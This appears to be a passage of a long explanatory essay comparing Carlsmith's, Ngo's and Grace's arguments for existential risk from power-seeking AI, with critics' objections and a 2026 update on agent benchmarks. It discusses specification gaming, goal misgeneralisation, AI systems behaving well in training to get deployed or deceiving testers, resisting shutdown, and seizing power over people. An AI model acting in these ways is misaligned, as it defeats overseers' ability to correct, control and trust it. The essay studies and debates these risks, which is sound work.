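An AI system has **advanced capability** if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at a high level, bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller ones working together, as long as they can almost fully automate the tasks. It need not match people at every task, let alone be superintelligent. Carlsmith deliberately set the bar low because he was looking for a level of ability that a dangerous system would need, and he accepted that some systems above it might not be very threatening.

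**Agentic planning** means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A machine qualifies if its behaviour is similar enough that people can predict it in the same way. By this test, the Go-playing program AlphaGo is a planner and a thermostat is not. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not planning in this sense unless it does so to achieve some objective of its own.

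A system has **strategic awareness** if the models it uses for planning represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board.

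Carlsmith also listed what he was not assuming about an agentic planner. Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant, and it need not have an explicit formula for them or be able to modify itself. In the dispute of 2016 and 2017, Cegłowski had listed a drive towards repeated self-improvement as the sixth premise of Bostrom's argument, but a machine that could never change itself would still fit Carlsmith's definition.

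The word "incentives" in premise 2 has a broad meaning. Suppose people will pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood. Carlsmith would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, premise 2 could be true even if nobody particularly wanted a machine that plans and understands power, as long as building one were the cheapest way to get the work done.

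### Full and practical alignment

Carlsmith did not count an AI system's mistakes as misalignment. If a system designed to make money on the stock market tries to do so but buys the wrong shares, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, because nothing is wrong with its objectives. Misaligned behaviour is typically competent, more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation.

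A system is fully aligned if no physically possible input would make it behave in a misaligned way. Physically possible events include very unlikely ones, such as Carlsmith's example of a nuclear bomb, a ten-kilometre asteroid and a bolt of lightning all striking the same bridge in Indiana at the same moment. A system is practically aligned if it avoids misaligned behaviour on the inputs it will in fact receive. Its designers could achieve this by giving it good objectives, or by keeping it out of situations in which bad objectives would make it behave in a misaligned way.

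Even full alignment is a more modest aim than giving a machine human values. A cleaning robot does not need to know its owner's politics, and a system that shuts down or asks for guidance whenever it meets something unexpected could be fully aligned. Yudkowsky's 2013 list implied a much stricter standard.

Carlsmith then narrowed the question to power-seeking. He imagined an AI system that is supposed to supply electricity to two towns but, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and perhaps very harmful, but it does not threaten the whole future. The system would become power-seeking if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted people who tried to remove it from the grid.

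Premise 3 is that systems that would not seek power on the inputs they actually receive will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would still want to deploy. Showing that nobody can build a fully aligned machine would not establish this. Carlsmith expected full alignment with respect to power-seeking to be very difficult, but gave premise 3 a probability of only 40% because he found it much harder to judge how difficult alignment would be on the inputs systems actually receive. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many of the dangerous systems unless they successfully deceived their testers.

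Instrumental convergence appears as a hypothesis supporting premise 3, not as one of the six premises. The hypothesis is that if an APS system plans in pursuit of flawed objectives, people should expect by default that some inputs would lead it to seek power. The orthogonality thesis is not a numbered premise either.

### Multiplying the premises

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the supposition that the earlier ones were true. Since they are conditional in this way, multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true:

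0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives to build them are strong | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. It permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
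| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In the last column, the chance that the first four premises are all true is 13.5%. In 60% of those cases, the damage does not grow into permanent disempowerment. That leaves a chance of about 8% that AI systems seeking power do at least a trillion dollars of damage but people stay in control, which is more than the 5.4% chance that people lose control. Premise 1 also lowers the total considerably. If it were certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, the other five numbers would give about 7.9%.

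Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on his numbers. When he tried low and high figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Because the total is a product of six probabilities, moderate changes in each can change it a lot. If all six were equal, 46% each would give 1%, 61% would give his 5%, and 86% would give 40%. Even his best guess varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking that does not fit all the premises. He did not count other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as people misusing AI that obeys them.

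He had two more general doubts. The scenario felt like a very specific vision of the future, and he thought such visions are usually wrong. He had also discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues, who were heavily selected for being worried about AI. He tried to allow for both doubts in the numbers, though only hazily.

Carlsmith added an appendix with only three premises to address the objection, known as the multiple stage fallacy, that splitting an argument into many steps can distort the total. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the dangerous ones causing an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%, which he rounded to 5%. The agreement with his six-premise estimate is weak evidence, because he had tried to make the versions consistent and admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

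In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers cannot tell from it where he had changed his mind. Raising the two 40% figures to 57% would be enough to double the result.

### The shorter version

In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2023) announced that he had cut the report to less than half its length for a book. Later writers cite this version as Carlsmith 2025, the year Oxford University Press published *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the editors, used its premises in his paper *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The premises still refer to 2070, and each is still conditional on those before it. Thorstad treated the 2021 wording as a slightly expanded form of the same argument.

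The biggest change is in Carlsmith's estimate of the risk, which was about 5% in the original 2021 text and is now more than 10% in the conclusion. The conclusion also compares AI to "a second advanced species", which brings it closer to Ngo's framing. But the comparison serves to describe the danger, and the case still depends on the premises about power-seeking.

### What Carlsmith played down

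Carlsmith wrote that he focused less than some earlier authors on an extremely rapid rise in AI capability, recursive self-improvement, and scenarios in which one actor comes to dominate the world. He also tried not to rely on models of utility maximisation, in which an agent always chooses whatever scores highest on a single consistent measure of value. These ideas were prominent in the case that critics attacked in 2016 and 2017, and none appears in his six premises.

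Carlsmith played down the speed at which capability rises, but he returned to it when he discussed whether people could correct failures after deployment. There he separated five senses of take-off. An objection to a rapid rise in capability could therefore still lower someone's estimate for premise 5 without contradicting its wording.

He also said he wanted to incorporate objections and new framings that had appeared since the early work on AI risk. A footnote gives examples by the AI researchers Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the engineer Eric Drexler, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and Garfinkel. Carlsmith left an explicit formula for objectives out of his definition of planning partly in response to Hubinger and colleagues, and allowed many simple systems to form one planner partly in response to Drexler. His list of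 reasons why the economy might not need APS systems drew heavily on an unpublished document by Garfinkel.

All the examples in that footnote date from 2018 or later. Carlsmith's bibliography includes Cegłowski's talk, which he cited when discussing whether people naturally seek power, but nothing by Kelly, Brooks or Chollet. He was answering later critics, so anyone who wants to know how the 2017 essays bear on his argument has to match the essays' objections to his premises one at a time.

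### Three outlines compared

Katja Grace, who had argued for AI risk without a sudden jump, set out the case again in August 2022. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, based her outline on countless conversations with people concerned about AI risk and on various reading. It has three steps:

- **I.** If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
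- **II.** If they build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
- **III.** If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

She used "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human. She wrote the outline to list the gaps in it. The outline is therefore useful as an outsider's guide to what people in the field were saying by 2022, whereas Ngo and Carlsmith each wrote a version they were prepared to defend.

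| Claim | Ngo 2020 | Carlsmith 2021 | Grace 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI will arrive | Premise 1: much more intelligent than people | Premise 1: feasible by 2070, with a lower bar for ability | Assumed in the "if" of step I |
| It will pursue goals | Premise 2: long-term and large-scale | Definition of APS, and premise 2 on incentives | Step I |
| Its goals will be bad | Premise 3 | Premise 3: safe systems are much harder to build | Step II: about as bad as an empty universe |
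| People will deploy it and it will do great harm | No separate premise | Premise 4: over $1 trillion | No separate step |
| It will take control from people | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Step III |
| This will be an existential catastrophe | Part of the second species argument | Premise 6 | Follows from steps II and III |

Unlike Cegłowski's and Kelly's lists, all three outlines include bad goals and the ability to take control. They differ mostly in how finely they divide the argument. Carlsmith's premises 4, 5 and 6 cover what Ngo put into his fourth premise. This division allows for a period in which AI systems do serious damage and people still have time to respond. Only Carlsmith set a date or a level of damage, and only he made it a separate premise that losing control would be bad. Grace had no premise about powerful AI arriving, so doubts about timing do not affect her outline.

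Carlsmith's argument requires only that a machine's goals lead it to seek power its designers did not intend it to have, even if those goals are not terrible in themselves. Premise 6 then adds that losing control in this way would be a catastrophe. Grace's step II makes a much stronger claim about the goals, so someone who thinks a slightly misaligned AI might still create a fairly good future can reject it directly. To reject Carlsmith's argument, the same person would have to argue that such an AI would not seek power, would not succeed in taking it, or would use it well.

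Grouping Carlsmith's numbers to fit Ngo's four premises gives 65%, 80%, 40% and about 25%, where the last is the product of Carlsmith's figures for his premises 4, 5 and 6. Carlsmith was most confident that there would be strong incentives to build machines that plan, the closest match in his argument to the premise Ngo trusted least. He was least confident about the final loss of control, which Ngo ranked second in confidence.

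Much of this comes from the wording. Ngo's agents must have long-term, large-scale goals, while Carlsmith's planners may have small or short-lived ones, which makes such planners easier to expect. Ngo's fourth premise also begins with machines much more intelligent than people, and he was describing what might happen without a concerted effort to prevent it. Carlsmith began with weaker machines and tried to forecast what people would actually do, including how they would respond to early failures. Assuming less capable machines makes the early premises easier to accept and the later ones harder. Comparing the two arguments premise by premise can therefore make Ngo and Carlsmith seem to disagree where they have only divided the argument differently.

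Grace's outline includes the intelligence explosion as one of several ways to support step III. In the outline, AI might destroy humanity rapidly or gradually accumulate power and resources, and either would be enough for that step. Rapid destruction might follow an intelligence explosion, or it might need only very powerful abilities in areas such as technology design and strategy.

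## The premises about capable machines that pursue goals

Ngo and Carlsmith both begin with machines that are very capable and that pursue goals. Ngo gave each property its own premise. Carlsmith put both into his definition of an APS system, then considered whether such systems will be feasible by 2070 (premise 1) and whether people will have strong incentives to build them (premise 2). The later premises, about bad goals and loss of control, apply only if someone builds such machines. Kelly made the best-known objection about capability in 2017. Eric Drexler and Katja Grace, who had both worked on AI risk, made the best objections about goals.

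### Kelly's objection to "smarter than humans"

Kelly thought that most technical people imagine intelligence as something like loudness. They draw a line from a small animal to a genius, which is then easy to extend past the genius. He compared this to the old ladder of evolution, on which fish lead to reptiles, reptiles to mammals and mammals to people. A better picture of evolution is a disc with the earliest life at its centre and every living species on its rim. Bacteria, cockroaches and people all have the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind them, so none is more evolved than the others.

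Kelly also rejected the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. He argued that such a scale should let us rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a horse and a gorilla, and that nobody has evidence of such an order. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less capable in other ways. Machines are just as uneven, since a calculator excels at arithmetic but is useless for everything else. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

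In the copy of the essay on The Technium, Kelly next argued from engineering that no design can be the best in every respect, so a mind that did everything would do each thing worse than a specialist. After two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expected AI to develop in the same way, into hundreds of new kinds of mind that are "extra-human" without being superhuman. He also doubted that intelligence could go far beyond the human level. He wrote that every physical quantity known to science is finite, so intelligence probably is too, and people might already be at or near the limit.

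### The replies

The reply to Kelly from Princeton's CITP takes no position on whether human intelligence has many dimensions, but argues that comparisons would still be meaningful if it did. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting, and every major-league centre fielder is a far better player than the author because they are far better at all of these. By this standard, one mind is more intelligent than another if it is superior in every dimension. Many pairs of minds, such as a squirrel and an octopus, could not be ranked this way, but a machine that surpassed people in every dimension would clearly be smarter than they are. It would probably surpass them gradually, one dimension at a time. A commenter fairly objected that everyone knows which skills make a good centre fielder, but there is no agreed list for intelligence.

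A machine could also be dangerous long before it was superior in every dimension, and Carlsmith required less. In a footnote, he agreed that intelligence is highly multi-dimensional but pointed out that houses are too, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. The mansion may still be worse in some ways, such as heating costs. By "more intelligent" he meant only better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and he invited anyone who disliked the word to substitute that list. The comparison works when the difference is large but is less helpful in closer cases, where the answer depends on how much weight each ability gets.

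*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) had already parodied the objection when Kelly's essay came out. The paper is dated 1 April, more than three weeks before the essay, and gives seven mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a person. One is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, since it could refer to height, weight, volume, or perhaps the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. On this argument, any machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others, so predictions of larger machines are confused. Another is that a machine and a person together will always be larger than the machine alone.

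The spoof shows that a comparison can make sense even when there are many ways to measure it, so Kelly was wrong that comparing machine and human intelligence has no meaning. But it does not rebut his prediction that machine abilities would stay uneven, which was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time. A ship is longer, heavier and bulkier than a person because measures of size tend to rise together. Machine abilities did not rise together in 2017, when the best Go player in the world was a program that could only play Go.

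Carlsmith addressed whether people are near the limit of intelligence by listing the constraints on a human brain. It has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a computer chip can run about ten million times faster, and signals travel along nerves at about a millionth of the speed of light. These constraints make it unlikely that evolution happened to stop at the best mind that physics allows, though they don't prove that a faster or larger system would think better. The argument for AI risk only requires the limit to be some way above us, so Kelly may be right that intelligence is finite without refuting it.

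### What survives a definition by tasks

Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability avoids most of this dispute because it is about performance at tasks that bring power, and applying it doesn't require ranking minds. A squirrel's memory for acorns is irrelevant because it gives the squirrel no power over people. Kelly's point about specialists matters less, since Carlsmith allowed one "system" to consist of many smaller ones. A hundred narrow programs that together automated military strategy would meet the definition. So would a machine whose thinking was nothing like a person's, so Kelly's argument that only something like living tissue could think as people do at a reasonable speed does not count against it.

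Ngo's first premise is more open to objection because it compares the overall intelligence of machines and people. He needs a reply, and could use the example of the centre fielder or the mansion.

Kelly's objection still has some force against Carlsmith. A system might be excellent at designing proteins and very bad at persuasion, and seizing power could well require both. Carlsmith also conceded that his standard is imprecise and that the tasks which bring power can vary greatly as society and technology change. And if abilities are scattered, success at one task is weak evidence about the next. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a recent philosophical paper, defends a view close to Kelly's on this point. It predicts that AI will combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single field, and will make surprising errors that few people would make. But it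 keeps the idea of general intelligence, defined as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and denies only that anyone can reduce this ability to a single number without being arbitrary. So a reader can agree with Kelly that intelligence has no single scale and still expect machines to become more capable than people at most tasks that matter.

### Ngo on what makes a system goal-directed

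A very capable machine might have no goals, just as a calculator has no goal of giving the right answer. Ngo therefore distinguished between the objective that designers use to select a system and any goals the system itself has. Insects live in complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, but they don't understand what those instincts achieve. Ngo thought the game-playing programs of 2020 were probably similar.

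He found the existing definitions of a goal unsatisfactory. One standard approach describes an agent as maximising utility. But practically any behaviour maximises some measure of value, so this description does not help anyone predict what a powerful AI would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as having goals whenever this helps to predict its behaviour. Ngo replied that it only helps someone who already has a good idea of what the goals are likely to be. *AGI safety from first principles* instead describes goal-directedness as a combination of six traits, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

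| Trait | What the system does | What lacking it could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A language model with a detailed picture of the world that leaves out the model itself |
| Planning | Considers many possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering system that only considers which subproblem to solve next |
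| Consequentialism | Chooses among plans by how good their outcomes are | An agent that follows certain rules whatever happens |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or far in the future | An agent that cares only about small, nearby events |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A person with conflicting desires, or a group whose members want different things |
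| Flexibility | Changes its plans as circumstances change | A system that can carry out a plan but cannot rethink it |

A satellite navigator has a little consequentialism because it routes drivers around heavy traffic. The AGI in the classic arguments has all six traits, so it can recognize that power would help it and act accordingly. Even so, it might never seek power if its goal were to remain subordinate to people.

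Ngo thought that these traits develop only if something in training selects for them, rather than coming automatically with intelligence. He could imagine language models that answer questions no person can answer but have none of the six traits, much as the human visual system is very useful but has no goals of its own. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that the mental skills people find hardest are often the easiest for machines. If it holds here, it might be easier to build a machine that does scientific research than one that wants something.

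But training might still select for goals. If developers train an AI in a rich simulated world, or through very long conversations, the versions that think far ahead will generally do better. Competition with other AI systems would probably strengthen this effect. Ngo also expected that if several training methods worked, economic pressure would favour the ones that produce the most agentic systems, because a system that can work out for itself how to do a broad task is more useful than one that needs specific training for each part.

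Scale is the trait that training seems least likely to produce directly, since no training task is as long or as broad as running a company for ten years. Scale matters to the danger because, as Grace pointed out, someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to gather resources. Ngo thought large goals might still develop from small ones. Evolution never favoured people for caring about what happens centuries from now, yet some people devote their lives to it. Similarly, an AI rewarded for collecting resources in a simulation might come to want as many resources as possible. Developers may also aim for long-term goals, because some valuable jobs require them.

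This argument rests on one example, the human species, and Ngo pointed out that people took over the world without anybody planning centuries ahead. Many individuals each invented a slightly better tool or explored slightly further. Human history is therefore not good evidence that intelligence leads to large-scale goals, though it does suggest that many agents with modest ambitions can together transform the planet.

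### Carlsmith's 20% doubt

Carlsmith's APS systems need something like the first three of Ngo's traits, but they can do without scale and without much coherence.

For premise 1, Carlsmith relied partly on other people's forecasts. In April 2021, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first publicly known AGI was 2038. A 2017 survey of experts produced answers that Carlsmith called notably inconsistent. Depending on the question's wording, the median expert gave a probability of more than 30% or more than 50% that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066, but only 3% or 10% that all labour would be automated by then. Carlsmith settled on a 65% probability of APS systems by 2070.

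Carlsmith's 80% for premise 2 leaves a 20% chance that people won't have much reason to build machines that plan with an understanding of power. Many tasks, such as translation or classifying proteins, do not seem to require such planning. Specialised systems may do better work, as Kelly also thought. Developers might avoid planners because they are risky or might deserve moral concern. Carlsmith was also wary of arguing that machines will need an ability because people use it to do the same task. He thought such predictions had a poor record. For example, people might have expected a car to need a broad understanding of what is going on before it could drive itself, but the self-driving cars of 2021 had little of it.

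Carlsmith nonetheless gave three reasons to expect APS systems. First, planning and strategic awareness are useful for many things people want done, from running experiments to winning elections. Second, even when a task doesn't require them, the most efficient way to automate it may be to train one general planner and then adapt it, especially when there is little data to train a specialist on. He credited this suggestion to Ngo. Third, planning might develop by accident in a system whose designers only wanted it to predict text. Carlsmith gave most weight to usefulness, and wrote that he would find it a substantial comfort if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

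### Drexler's alternative

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI would develop as "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform some task for people, and not as a single agent with aims of its own. Unlike Kelly, he expected AI to reach superintelligent levels. He had circulated the text in instalments from December 2016 to November 2018, so he was questioning the standard picture within the AI safety community while Kelly and the other critics were attacking it in public.

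Drexler's argument starts from the fact that AI research is made up of tasks. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate these too. People will then have systems that are very good at building other AI systems. Whenever somebody wants a new ability, such as designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, these systems can build something that provides it. General intelligence therefore belongs to the whole development process, and no single product needs to have all of it. A machine that could improve itself could first be used to improve other systems, and Drexler saw no compelling practical reason to confine that ability to one opaque agent.

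Great knowledge also does not require large goals. Drexler's example is a superhuman translator. It might know a great deal about psychology, history and geophysics, but its task would still be to turn one text into another and stop. Making it better at this task would remove any computation spent on something else. Components of a well-optimised system, he wrote, would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Developers could also test the parts separately, have rival systems check one another's work, and keep people in charge of what the services are for.

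This is the best case against premise 2 because it is compatible with AI becoming nearly as capable as the sceptic's opponents predict. The claim is that nobody needs the dangerous kind of agent to get that capability.

Carlsmith took the idea seriously, but thought that a collection of harmless parts might together be an APS system. For example, a company might automate its chief executive with several programs. One proposes plans, a second predicts how much each plan would earn, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider it legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into jobs for other programs. None of them has the goal of making the company rich, but together they plan towards that goal with an understanding of the world. People could supervise some of the steps, although Carlsmith expected competition to push them out as the machines became faster.

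Drexler conceded that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that the services he described would make unsafe agents easier to build. He thought somebody would probably create AGI unless others prevented it, because so many people want to. He hoped that by then society would have superhuman help in controlling it. So he disagreed with Carlsmith more about how much the economy needs dangerous agents, and what else will exist when they arrive, than about whether they will ever exist.

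### Grace's objection

Grace accepted that useful AI might pursue goals, but suspected that writers on AI risk were using "goal-directed" in two senses. In the first sense, a machine always does whatever best serves its goal, which makes almost any goal dangerous. For example, a machine whose goal is to make everything red and one whose goal is to make everything a cube could in principle agree on red cubes, but they will still fight over energy. In the second sense, which describes what customers will pay for, a machine only has to get a job done reasonably well.

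No real system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are impossibly long. Grace therefore called every real goal-directed system a "pseudo-agent" and arranged these systems along a rough spectrum. A thermostat sits near one end, and a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by renovating the house, paying for research and building a mining empire sits much further along. A robot could tidy a house using an enormous set of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, without ever looking for a strange new way to make the house tidier. Grace called systems like this "weak pseudo-agents".

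She thought buyers might prefer machines with weaker agency. If strong maximisers tend to cause disaster when their goals are slightly wrong, they should also cause their owners many smaller problems. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. The market would still tolerate more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyers, but she saw no reason to expect a very high degree of agency.

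Some theorists reply that a partly coherent agent will want to make itself more coherent, since inconsistent preferences make it waste resources. Grace answered that the attempt can fail. Suppose a machine prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. If it notices the inconsistency involving oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

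The objection is serious for Ngo's second premise, which requires agents with long-term, large-scale goals. It is less serious for Carlsmith's, because he deliberately avoided models of utility maximisation and required only that a machine plan roughly as people do. Grace thought that people, though not very far along the spectrum, are already enough like maximisers to be alarming. To use her objection against Carlsmith, a critic would have to show that machines that plan less than people do will meet economic demand.

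### The premises at the end of 2026

There is now good evidence on some of this. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best AI agent they tested did work at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5% of real freelance projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its new model in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2". Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the same score, at the high effort setting, and scores between 17.9% and 21.3% for three other models. The best result had risen more than sixteenfold in about thirteen months. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

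These results count against Kelly's claim that a general-purpose mind must do everything badly. The models in Anthropic's table are general-purpose, and they also operate computers, control simulated robots and answer difficult exam questions. The results fit better with Kelly's claim that intelligence has no single ladder. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the next model by about 25 percentage points in the robot simulation but by less than one point in reading charts, and it scores slightly below another model on one of two measures of knowledge work.

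The figures alone do not establish that APS systems exist, because matching a professional on 41.3% of freelance projects is different from outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power. But the deadline in premise 1 is 2070, and Carlsmith's 65% now looks too low. The view of Kelly and Brooks that such machines are remote looks less plausible than it once did.

Premise 2 has also become much more probable. In 2021 AI systems mostly did not plan, and Carlsmith could count this as a point against the premise because it might indicate what the economy would want. Companies now compete to sell agents that take on a whole project and work out the steps. The risks have not deterred them altogether. Anthropic launched the earlier Claude Fable 5 as a model from its most capable class that it had made safe for general use, and advertised its software engineering and scientific research.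 Grace had described a possible world in which the pressure towards agents was weak and most demand went to systems that simply turn one kind of input into another, but this has not happened.

In another of her scenarios, which is still possible, AI systems make strategic plans to increase Walmart's profits but never do anything shocking, because they behave like someone doing a job rather than something maximising a number. Part of Drexler's model has held up too. A freelance project has a client, a specification and an end, so an agent that completes one is much like one of his services. Buyers have shown that they want a general agent for bounded tasks, but not that they want one with open-ended goals that rewrites itself, which was the kind Drexler said had no compelling value.

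It is also unclear how far these agents have strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. He expected that it would be hard to keep a model trained on large amounts of internet text from learning about its own situation, and present models can readily discuss what would happen if they had more computing power or if someone tried to switch them off. But strategic awareness also requires them to use this knowledge when they plan, and most freelance projects give them no occasion to do so.

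If premises 1 and 2 were certain and Carlsmith's other four numbers stayed the same, his total would rise from about 5% to about 10%. Ngo's second premise has gained less support, because the number of projects an agent finishes can't establish what goals it has. An agent that wants only to do the job could get the same score as one that does the job well because doing so serves a larger aim.

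## The premises about misaligned goals and power-seeking

Ngo's third premise is only that the machines' goals will be misaligned by default. Carlsmith's third premise is about the difficulty of building safe APS systems, and his fourth is about the damage that dangerous ones would do. They combine the claim that a system's goals will often go wrong with the claim that a capable planner with the wrong goals will usually seek power. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second.

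### How goals could go wrong

Developers mostly shape a modern AI system's goals indirectly, by rewarding some kinds of behaviour in training. One danger is that they reward the wrong thing, because they can only reward what they can measure. A measure that usually tracks what they want may stop tracking it once somebody pursues it hard enough. Carlsmith called such a measure a proxy and gave examples from human affairs. Paying railway builders by the mile encourages them to lay unnecessary track, and paying people for dead cobras leads them to breed cobras. Similar behaviour in AI systems is called specification gaming. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a program that was rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing video game. The program steered in circles instead of racing to win, because circling scored more points.

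That mistake is easy to fix, but Carlsmith expected such mistakes to become harder to fix as machines improve, because people value AI partly for finding solutions nobody would have thought of. Developers can't predict how a measure will fail if they can't foresee how a machine will pursue it. Human feedback should help, since a person can object to behaviour that no formula would catch. But it also rewards the machine for looking good to its judges, who may approve of something they would condemn if they understood it.

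Even a perfect measure might not be enough, because training in effect searches through many possible versions of a system and keeps the ones that score well, and a version can score well for the wrong reason. In an example Carlsmith took from Hubinger, developers train a system to find the way out of a maze, and a green arrow happens to mark every exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows, and in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else, it will go to the arrow. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation. Bales and colleagues describe a real experiment in which a system learned to collect apples and avoid monsters in a virtual world. Shields helped against the monsters, so it learned to collect those too, and it kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

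Carlsmith gave several reasons why this might happen often. The substitute goal may be simpler to learn than the intended one, or bring results sooner. A system that understands its situation may also behave well in training so that people will deploy it, whatever its goals are. Many different goals would give it this reason to behave well, and only a few of them match what its developers want. But a system that knows the developers' criteria and cares about meeting them might perform best, in which case training would favor it. He considered the frequency of the problem an open empirical question.

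All this would matter less if developers could inspect a system and identify its goals. Carlsmith hoped they might learn how. But David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, agrees that even current systems are difficult to interpret. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he adds that a system that wanted to disempower people would gain little by telling them.

Because premise 3 is about difficulty, developers' other options also matter. They could try to give a system only short-term goals, which leave it little reason to gather power, or keep its abilities narrow, or control its circumstances. Carlsmith compared this last approach to hiring a contractor who wants money for himself. The employer can pay him for the work, keep him away from the company's bank account and rely on the law to discourage theft, all without changing his goals. These measures stop working if the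 contractor becomes very good at hacking. The other two approaches may also be hard to maintain, because customers will want machines that can run a factory for years and competitors will keep making theirs more capable.

### Why a wrong goal might lead to a search for power

*AGI safety from first principles* lists three ways in which AI systems could end up with too much power. They might seek power as a means to something else, they might want it for its own sake, or people might give it to them. Most of the debate has been about the first.

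Carlsmith argues that power is, almost by definition, what helps an agent achieve its objectives, and that an APS system can work out the effects of having power. So if the system has an objective its designers did not intend, and power would serve that objective, the system can notice this and act on it.

His evidence was an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to control objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, the seekers learned to climb in over a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. However, the simulated world was very simple, and the researchers had not been trying to discourage this behaviour.

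Carlsmith presented the link between bad goals and power-seeking as an empirical claim that might have exceptions. In his example, a system that supplies electricity to only one of two towns might plan in pursuit of that bad objective without ever considering plans to gain power, perhaps because training had discouraged them. He thought this would be hard to arrange, because the system would have to know that power would help and consistently ignore that fact. Garfinkel suggested to him that people, similarly, rarely consider murder as a way to get what they want. Carlsmith answered that murder seldom gets people what they want, and that they consider it more often when it does. He still named this part of the argument as one of the places where its abstractions were most likely to mislead.

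An AI may not pursue everything that is supposed to be useful for any goal. Bales and colleagues report an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself, because it could not be sure of controlling the goals of its improved successor. If Salib is right, this counts against the claim that Cegłowski listed as Bostrom's sixth premise, but it weakens Carlsmith's argument much less, since an AI could still want money, computers and freedom from interference.

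### Cegłowski's complex minds

Cegłowski did not believe that a very intelligent machine would devote itself to paperclips. He argued in his talk, published on Idle Words, that complex motives may be part of intelligence. He thought a paperclip machine would probably spend its time writing poems about paperclips or arguing about them online. He also suggested that an AI might be as unambitious as his former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who did nothing but lie around smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*.

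Matthew Gray, replying for MIRI, distinguished a mind's understanding from its goals. He gave the example of a company that tries only to maximise its net present value, which is a simple goal but requires a complicated organisation and plans. He added that complex goals need not be humane. He agreed that people are not maximisers, and took this as a sign that developers might be able to build machines with limited aims. But he did not expect such machines by default, because the mathematics of AI makes maximising easier to specify than laziness, and because nobody would profit from a machine that only plays *World of Warcraft*.

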